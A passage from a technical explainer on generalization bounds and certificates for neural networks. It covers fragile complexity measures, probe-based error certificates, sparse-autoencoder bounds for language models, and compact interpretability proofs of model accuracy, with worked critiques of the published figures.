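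An example shows where the 12.5 comes from. Suppose there are 10,000 images with yes-or-no labels, and the class contains a network for every possible labelling. A developer trains a network on 5,000 of the images, and it gets all of them right. In one case, it also gets the other 5,000 right, so its error over all the images is zero. In another case, the true labels of the other 5,000 are unrelated to its answers, so it gets about half of them wrong, and its error over all the images is 25 percent. The formula must give the same number in both cases because the training set and the network are the same. An estimate of 12.5 percent is off by 12.5 points in each case. An upper bound that covers the second case is 25 points too high in the first, and the formula can't rank the two cases.

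The proof shows that any formula fails for a large share of the possible combinations. A second theorem covers formulas that also depend on the training algorithm. If an algorithm learns certain groups of tasks well, no such formula can be tight for it on every distribution. In one example with 11 possible labels, no formula comes within 0.45 of the true error more than 60 percent of the time, while a coin toss does so 50 percent of the time.

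Gastpar and colleagues allow two ways for a bound to be tight. It can rely on assumptions about the data distribution, such as a link between how images look and their labels, or on the assumption that the training algorithm cannot learn the groups of tasks the second theorem requires. They acknowledge disagreement about which published bounds their theorems cover, and about whether tightness on every task matters when people can check a bound on the network they have. Tightness on every task seems not to matter for an assessor who has one network and can check the bound on it.

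### A small change in training, a large change in the measure

The ranking tests check only whether a measure puts two networks in the same order as their errors. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, also examined how much a measure changes and whether it tracks the error as the data change. They call a measure fragile if small changes in training alter it drastically while the network performs about as well as before, or if it fails to reflect clear differences between datasets.

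They trained ResNet-50, an image classifier with 50 layers, on between 100 and 50,000 images from FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They used two common optimizers, SGD with momentum and Adam. The test error followed a similar course in all three of these setups, but the path norm did not:

| Optimizer | Learning rate | Path norm | As the training set grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 0.01 | Started near 100,000 | Fell steadily |
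| Adam | 0.01 | Near 0.1 | Changed direction |
| Adam | 0.001 | Started between 100,000 and 1,000,000 | Fell about 10,000-fold |

The path norm also kept changing after the network had classified every training image correctly. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.01, it rose from about 0.01 to 1 during training and was still rising after the network had fit every image. With SGD, it was near 500 and slowly fell. When Zhang and Louis gave more of the training images wrong labels, the path norm rose at one learning rate and fell at another.

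One cause is that many networks contain normalization layers, which cancel the overall scale of the weights before them. Multiplying those weights by 10 then leaves the output unchanged but increases the path norm, because no later weights shrink to compensate. Zhang and Louis proved that, for such networks, an exponentially growing learning rate can produce the same function at every step as a constant one, but with ever larger weights. In their experiments on handwritten digits, the path norm and several PAC-Bayes measures grew by many orders of magnitude under such schedules, while the test error hardly changed.

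The swing from 0.1 to 100,000 is an extreme case. Across two datasets and three architectures, the path norm typically differed by a factor of about 3 between networks whose test errors were within 1 percentage point of each other. One of the better PAC-Bayes measures differed by a factor of about 1.7, and another, which scales the noise to the size of each weight, by only 9 percent. The product of the layers' spectral norms, the main part of the spectral bound, differed by a factor of about 10²⁸. The number of parameters didn't differ at all, but it ranks networks badly, so stability alone is not evidence that a measure works.

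The PAC-Bayes measure with the factor of 1.7 also gave almost no indication of which task a network had learned well. It compares the length of the weight vector with the amount of noise the network tolerates. For ResNet-50, its values were nearly identical on MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, although the actual errors were clearly different. As the training set grew, the errors fell fastest on MNIST and slowest on CIFAR-10.

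Zhang and Louis also discuss an objection to the audit. The optimizer can affect how well a network generalizes, so perhaps a measure should respond to it. They reply that it should respond only when the network's predictions change. This reply is convincing for the rescaled weights, where the two networks compute the same function. It is less convincing for the change from SGD to Adam, because two networks with similar test errors may still make different mistakes.

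### Measuring functions instead of weights

The measure that Zhang and Louis prefer avoids the trained weights altogether. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, derived it as a PAC-Bayes bound over functions. It starts from P, the probability that a network with random weights would label all n training examples correctly. For a yes-or-no task, the error ε of a function drawn at random from those that fit the training data satisfies

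−ln(1 − ε) < (ln(1/P) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ)) / (n − 1)

with probability at least 1 − δ over the training data and 1 − γ over the draw of the function. P is called the marginal likelihood. If the architecture favours functions that fit the data, P is larger and the bound is lower.

With 10,000 examples and δ = γ = 0.05, a P of e^−1,000 gives an error bound of 9.7 percent, and a P of e^−5,000 gives 39 percent. For random labels, P averages 2^−10,000, and the bound is 50 percent, the error rate of guessing by coin toss. The bound therefore depends on the labels, unlike the VC dimension.

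In the audit, this bound put the three datasets in the right order, followed the slopes of their error curves and rose as more labels were wrong. Another test shuffled the pixels of MNIST images. Applying the same shuffle to every image makes no difference to a fully connected network, and both its test error (about 3 percent) and the bound (14.2 percent) stayed the same. Shuffling each image independently at random destroyed the useful information, and the error rose to about 50 percent and the bound to 53.2 percent.

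A probability like e^−1,000 is too small to estimate by drawing random networks, so researchers approximate it with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that describes the architecture with infinitely wide layers. In this limit, the network doesn't learn features, meaning that training doesn't reshape its internal representation to suit the task. The bound therefore cannot reflect the effect of feature learning in real networks, which on some datasets strongly affects how fast the error falls with more data.

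It also ignores the optimizer, the learning rate and the length of training, so it gives the same value for two versions of a network that differ only in those settings, even if one is much better. Its stability in much of the audit therefore follows from its definition. Zhang and Louis acknowledge this and use the bound as a reference point rather than a final answer. Louis also helped devise the bound, so tests by other groups would be useful.

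A complexity measure can describe the trained function without depending on how the weights are scaled. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the size of a network's class scores on a fixed set of inputs. For each input, they subtract the average score over all classes, so scores of 3, 1 and 2 become 1, −1 and 0. They then square these numbers, add them up over all inputs and take the square root.

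They paired this and three other complexity measures with four kinds of sharpness. If one network is lower than another on both measures in a pair, it should have the smaller generalization gap. Suitable pairs predicted the order of the gaps well in most settings, and the measure based on outputs was more robust than those based on weights. But some settings remained unexplained, and the test can't rank two networks when one is sharper and the other more complex.

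### Checks before trusting a measure

If labelled held-out data are available, comparing networks on them is simpler and more reliable than any of these measures. A measure is worth considering when labels are scarce or when the aim is to understand why training works. Someone who wants to rely on one should train a set of networks like those it will have to rank, with several random seeds per configuration, and stop them all at the same training loss. They should then make the following changes one at a time:

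| Change | What a good measure should do |
|---|---|
| Depth, width, dropout or another setting | Put the networks in the same order as their gaps, in the worst comparison as well as on average |
| Optimizer or learning rate, with nearly the same test error | Stay about the same |
| Scale of the weights, with identical predictions | Stay exactly the same |
| More training after the network fits all training examples | Level off if the test error does |
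| More training data | Fall at about the same rate as the gap |
| Wrong labels or a harder dataset | Rise with the gap |
| Images from the intended place of use | Still rank the networks correctly there |

The results should include scores for training loss and parameter count on the same networks, since a new measure that can't beat them adds nothing. They should also leave out pairs of networks whose generalization gaps differ by less than the noise. If two equally good networks have error rates near 10 percent and make independent mistakes, chance alone can produce a difference of about 0.8 percentage points on 10,000 test images.

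## Certifying a network through its representations

A complexity measure can rank networks without guaranteeing anything about any of them. Some researchers have tried to derive a proven limit on a network's errors from measurements of its internals, such as a probe's accuracy. So far, a simpler test could always have given a tighter limit, so the value of these methods depends on what else they reveal about the network.

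### A nearest-neighbour probe with a guarantee

Göring and colleagues certify an image classifier using a nearest-neighbour probe on its last hidden layer. For CIFAR-10, the procedure is:

1. Split the 50,000 training images at random into five folds of 10,000. For each fold, train a new network (the fold network) on the other 40,000 images.
2. Label each image in the fold with the probe. It finds the k training images whose activations are closest and takes a majority vote of their labels. Count how often the probe is wrong.
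3. On the same images, count how often the probe and the fold network disagree.
4. On 10,000 further images, without labels, count how often the fold network disagrees with the full network, which trained on all 50,000 images.

Step 4 needs further images because the full network has already trained on the fold. Applying the disagreement argument of Bazinet and colleagues twice, from the probe to the fold network and from there to the full network, gives

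error of the full network ≤ probe error + probe–network disagreement + disagreement between the two networks

The last term measures how stable training is when a fifth of the data is missing. Each term also needs a margin for chance, which comes from the same kl inequality as the sharper PAC-Bayes bound. If the measured rate is q, the certified rate is the largest p for which kl(q‖p) ≤ c. The method tries seven values of k and five folds, so c is (ln(2 × 7 × 5 / 0.025) + ln 10,001) / 10,000 = 0.00171 for the first two terms and 0.00145 for the third. The number of weights doesn't appear in the bound.

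For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the formula gives these percentages:

| Term | Measured | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Probe error | 5.7 | 7.16 |
| Probe–network disagreement | 1.8 | 2.69 |
| Disagreement between the two networks | 1.2 | 1.88 |
| Sum | 8.7 | 11.73 |

The published bound is 12.4 percent, averaged over three training runs, and the network's test error is 4.3 percent. The guarantee applies to the network as trained, without added noise or compression. Bazinet and colleagues obtained a looser bound of 17.4 percent for a ResNet-18 with a surrogate, and Göring and colleagues get 13.0 percent on the same architecture.

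The plain held-out bound is much tighter still. With labels, the 10,000 images from step 4 would certify the full network's error at no more than 4.3 + 1.2 = 5.5 percent. Even without those labels, the probe makes the bound worse. The fold network disagrees with the full network on only 1.2 percent of images, so its error is at most about 4.3 + 1.2 = 5.5 percent. Measuring that error directly on the held-out fold would certify it at about 6.8 percent, and adding 1.88 for the disagreement between the networks would bound the full network's error at about 8.7 percent.

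The bound also loosens quickly on harder tasks because, as with other surrogates, an image that only the probe gets wrong counts twice. A fully connected network with a test error of 44.6 percent on CIFAR-10 has a bound of 95.5 percent, worse than the 90 percent error of random guessing. Göring and colleagues call this correct, because such networks "genuinely fail" on the task. But a network that gets more than half of the images right on a ten-class task has learned a good deal, so the bound is this high partly because it is loose.

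### What the separate terms show

The probe is mainly useful as a diagnostic tool. Göring and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks at widths from 1 to 32 times the usual size, some with 10 or 20 percent of the labels replaced at random. As such networks get wider, their test error can rise to a peak near the width at which they can just fit all the training labels, then fall again, a pattern called double descent. The probe's error fell steadily with width, while its disagreement with the network peaked near that width. So at the peak, the last hidden layer already separated the classes fairly well, but the final linear layer didn't use that separation effectively.

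They also tested whether this class geometry, in which activations for images of the same class lie close together, causes good generalization or merely accompanies it. They trained six-layer networks on the SVHN house numbers with an added penalty equal to the average squared cosine similarity between activations of images in the same class. The penalty is lowest when those activations are at right angles, so it spreads out the images within each class without restricting the network's answers. Training accuracy stayed near 100 percent, but test accuracy fell towards the 10 percent expected from guessing, and the probe got worse too. The same happened with four different activation functions.

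This is stronger evidence than a correlation across networks, because the researchers changed the geometry themselves. But each network was trained with a single random seed. The penalty also acted on every hidden layer for thousands of passes through the data, so it may have damaged other things that generalization depends on. An equally strong penalty on random pairs of images would be a useful control, similar to the removal of random directions in amnesic probing.

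In another experiment, Göring and colleagues added random noise to all the weights of a ResNet-18. At one noise level, the network's accuracy dropped to 67 percent, but a nearest-neighbour probe on its activations was still right 84 percent of the time. This suggests that PAC-Bayes bounds can be loose when they require the whole network to tolerate noise, because its final layer is fragile.

### Frozen features and new data

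The procedure is simpler for a pretrained network whose weights stay fixed, because there is no new network to train and so no need for folds. The assessor uses 80 percent of the labelled images as the probe's reference set and the other 20 percent to measure the probe's error. The bound applies to the probe, not to the pretrained network's own classifier, and it holds only if the features were fixed without using the target data.

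The probe had an error of 20.9 percent and a bound of 23.1 percent on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet when it used features from a large version of DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. On CIFAR-10, the error was 0.9 percent and the bound was 1.4 percent. The bound depends on how useful the features are, not on how many weights produced them. On CIFAR-10, a pretrained ResNet-18 had a bound of 20.1 percent, compared with 65.8 percent for the same architecture with random weights.

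Göring and colleagues say their certificate extends to distribution shift because it also worked on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of test images on which classifiers usually do worse. The DINOv2 probe's error there was 37.5 percent, and the bound on that error was 43.0 percent. They attribute the wider gap, 5.5 points instead of 2.2, to the harder setting.

Neither point holds up. The probe's reference images and its evaluation images both came from ImageNet-V2, with labels. The bound therefore covers new data from the same source, like every other bound of this kind. The wider gap also has a simpler explanation. ImageNet-V2 has 10,000 images, so a fifth of it is 2,000, compared with 10,000 for the ImageNet validation set. The formula for c here is

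c = (ln(7 / 0.05) + ln(n + 1)) / n

where n is the number of evaluation images. This gives 0.0014 for 10,000 images and 0.0063 for 2,000. The bounds that follow, with the gap in brackets, are:

| Data | Measured error | Bound with 10,000 images | Bound with 2,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 20.9% | 23.1% (2.2) | 25.7% (4.8) |
| ImageNet-V2 | 37.5% | 40.1% (2.6) | 43.0% (5.5) |

Both published bounds match the calculation. With equal sample sizes, the gaps would differ by less than a point. Even the rise in measured error is hard to attribute to the shift alone, because the probe had about 40 reference images per class for ImageNet and only 8 for ImageNet-V2.

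For the pneumonia network, a guarantee that extended to Indiana would have to work with reference images from the original hospitals and without labels from Indiana. The theorem doesn't cover that case.

### Counting the features of a language model

In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) count features instead of weights. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For GPT-2 Small, the dictionary has 24,576 features, of which they keep the 64 strongest for each token.

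They first run the model on calibration text and record which features ever appear. This set is the pool, and P is its size. They then replace the activations in one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, using only features from the pool, and measure the loss on N = 70,000 other passages of 32 tokens. With m for the size of the dictionary and B for the largest possible loss, the bound on the original model's loss is

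measured loss + reconstruction gap + ηB + B√((P ln(em/P) + ln(2/δ)) / 2N) + B√(ln(4/δ) / 2N)

The reconstruction gap is the average change in loss when the autoencoder's reconstructions replace the activations, and η is the share of inputs that need a feature outside the pool. The square-root term containing P is the finite-class bound applied to every pool of P features someone could have chosen.

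With B = 16.6 bits, δ = 0.05 and a pool of 24,399 features, the terms are 7.37 + 0.22 + 0.20 + 6.96 + 0.09 = 14.84 bits per token. Random guessing gives a loss of 15.62 bits, so the bound is barely non-vacuous. The measured loss is high partly because half of each prediction is a uniform guess, which can add up to one bit per token. With less calibration text, about a third of the inputs needed a feature outside the pool, and the bound rose to 20.11 bits. For the larger model Gemma-2B, the bound was 13.60 bits, compared with 17.97 for random guessing.

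Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that the held-out bound on the frozen model would be tighter, at most about 7.7 bits for GPT-2 Small. They argue that their own bound is worth having because it links the guarantee to the sparsity of the model's representation.

The numbers don't support that link very well. The pool contains more than 99 percent of the dictionary, so it is hardly sparse, and the formula doesn't include the number of features active at one time, which is small. Most of the 6.96 bits also comes from a crude approximation. Choosing a pool of 24,399 features amounts to choosing which 177 to leave out, and the logarithm of the number of ways to do that is about 1,050. The formula instead uses P ln(em/P), which is about 24,600. With the exact count, the term falls to 1.4 bits and the whole bound to 9.3. The term becomes this small because the pool leaves out so few features.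 If the pool were the entire dictionary, there would be only one possible choice, and it would add nothing to the bound.

They also propose using the number of active features to warn of unfamiliar inputs. In GPT-2 Small, the average was 52 for English text, 60 for computer code and 79 for random tokens. The count partly separates English from random tokens, but the counts for English have a standard deviation of about 18, so they overlap heavily with those for code. The suggested alarm at 500 features would catch few unfamiliar inputs. GPT-2's count never exceeded 419, even on random tokens. Gemma's reached 3,840, but its counts on random tokens had a mean of 78 and a standard deviation of 94, so at most 5 percent of them could have been above 500.

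### Shortening a proof by understanding the network

The guarantees so far all rest on samples of data. For a small enough task, a proof can instead establish how accurate a network is over every possible input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used such proofs to test how well they understood a network.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers, each with one attention head, trained to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running a network on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible lists proves its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92 percent across the networks. But each extra number in the list multiplies the work by 64, so lists of 20 numbers would require about 10³⁶ runs.

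The networks solve the task with an attention head that gives each number about 3.4 times the weight of the number one below it, and copies what it attends to. For the list 40, 39, 39, 39, the weight on 40 is 3.4 / (3.4 + 3), or about 53 percent, so the network outputs 40 by a narrow margin.

This knowledge shortens the proof. Because attention takes a weighted average, a network that is right on certain simpler lists must also be right on the full list. The simpler lists contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The proof can also ignore the order of the numbers by assuming the worst order. An even shorter proof groups all sufficiently small numbers together and assumes the worst case among them.

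| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler lists | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder estimates of how the parts add up | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first, and its guarantee is less than five points lower. With even fewer operations, the guarantee drops quickly. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was higher for networks whose attention followed the simple pattern more closely. So we can use proofs to judge an explanation, since a good one should make the proof shorter, the bound tighter, or both. A proof's length includes only the time needed to check it, not the time spent studying the network.

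In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used this to compare rival explanations. They trained networks to predict the result of doing one rearrangement of five objects after another, and built an idealized network from each explanation. They then calculated an upper bound on how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealized ones. The real network must be right on any input where the correct answer's lead in the idealized network is larger than that bound, so they counted those inputs.

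Wu and colleagues' own explanation guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time it took to run every input. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks, while an earlier explanation by other researchers guaranteed 0 percent for all of them. Many of the networks where the proof failed turned out to work differently from Wu and colleagues' description. A tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but they caution that a vacuous bound is only weak evidence against one, since turning an informal idea into a proof may waste information. Experiments on activations can seem to support a false explanation. The interventions that other researchers had used to support the earlier explanation gave similar results on a network where it could not be true.

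### What stops the proofs from scaling

Nonlinear layers are hard to summarize. Ten linear layers can be multiplied into a single matrix, which can be checked instead, but a ReLU between the layers prevents this. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) summarized one ReLU layer in networks that add two numbers and take the remainder after division by 59. They found that the layer approximates an integral, with each neuron supplying one rectangle under a curve. The error of such an approximation has a known upper limit, so they could bound the layer's output without running all 3,481 pairs of numbers. This worked because the task has an exact mathematical structure, which few real tasks have.

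A more general obstacle is noise, the many small contributions in a trained network that an explanation doesn't cover and that usually cancel out. A proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all have the same sign. For example, 100 independent contributions of 0.1 with random signs typically add up to about 1, but in the worst case they add up to 10. If the right answer leads by 5, the network is almost always right, but the proof fails because it can't rule out an error of 10. When Gross and colleagues simplified four matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, and the bound became trivial.

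Gross told Filan (2025), in *40*, an episode of a podcast on AI safety research, that this kind of randomness was the biggest problem to solve. He was advising projects that fine-tune networks to suppress the noise, and he had not yet seen anything that looked like a fundamental barrier. This is an expectation about future work that nobody has yet confirmed for a large model.

Researchers also had to write these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) sketches how to automate them with a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that describes many layers with one shared set of features. The proof follows the reconstruction error from layer to layer:

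error after this layer ≤ K × error after the previous layer + new error

K is the largest factor by which a layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.1, the bound on the total error after ten layers is 0.1 × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 102. In the experiments on a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories, the bounds were non-vacuous within a single nonlinear layer but vacuous for the whole model.

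Part of the new error arises when several features act on the same neuron, because the proof treats them separately. On average, the strongest feature supplied only 30 percent of a neuron's total input. Training the crosscoder with a penalty on the other features raised this share to 60 percent, with almost no loss in reconstruction accuracy. In one layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved about 60 percent of what the full reconstruction achieved when training included a suitable penalty, compared with 10 percent without the penalty. The penalty makes the features easier to analyse, but the result is still far from a guarantee for the model.

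Even a short proof of a network's accuracy would need an exact statement of the right answer for every input. That statement takes one line if the task is to find the largest of four numbers, but nobody can write one for X-rays. Running the network on a fixed set of labelled X-rays gives its exact accuracy on that set without a proof, but a hospital needs to know how accurate it is for patients outside the set.
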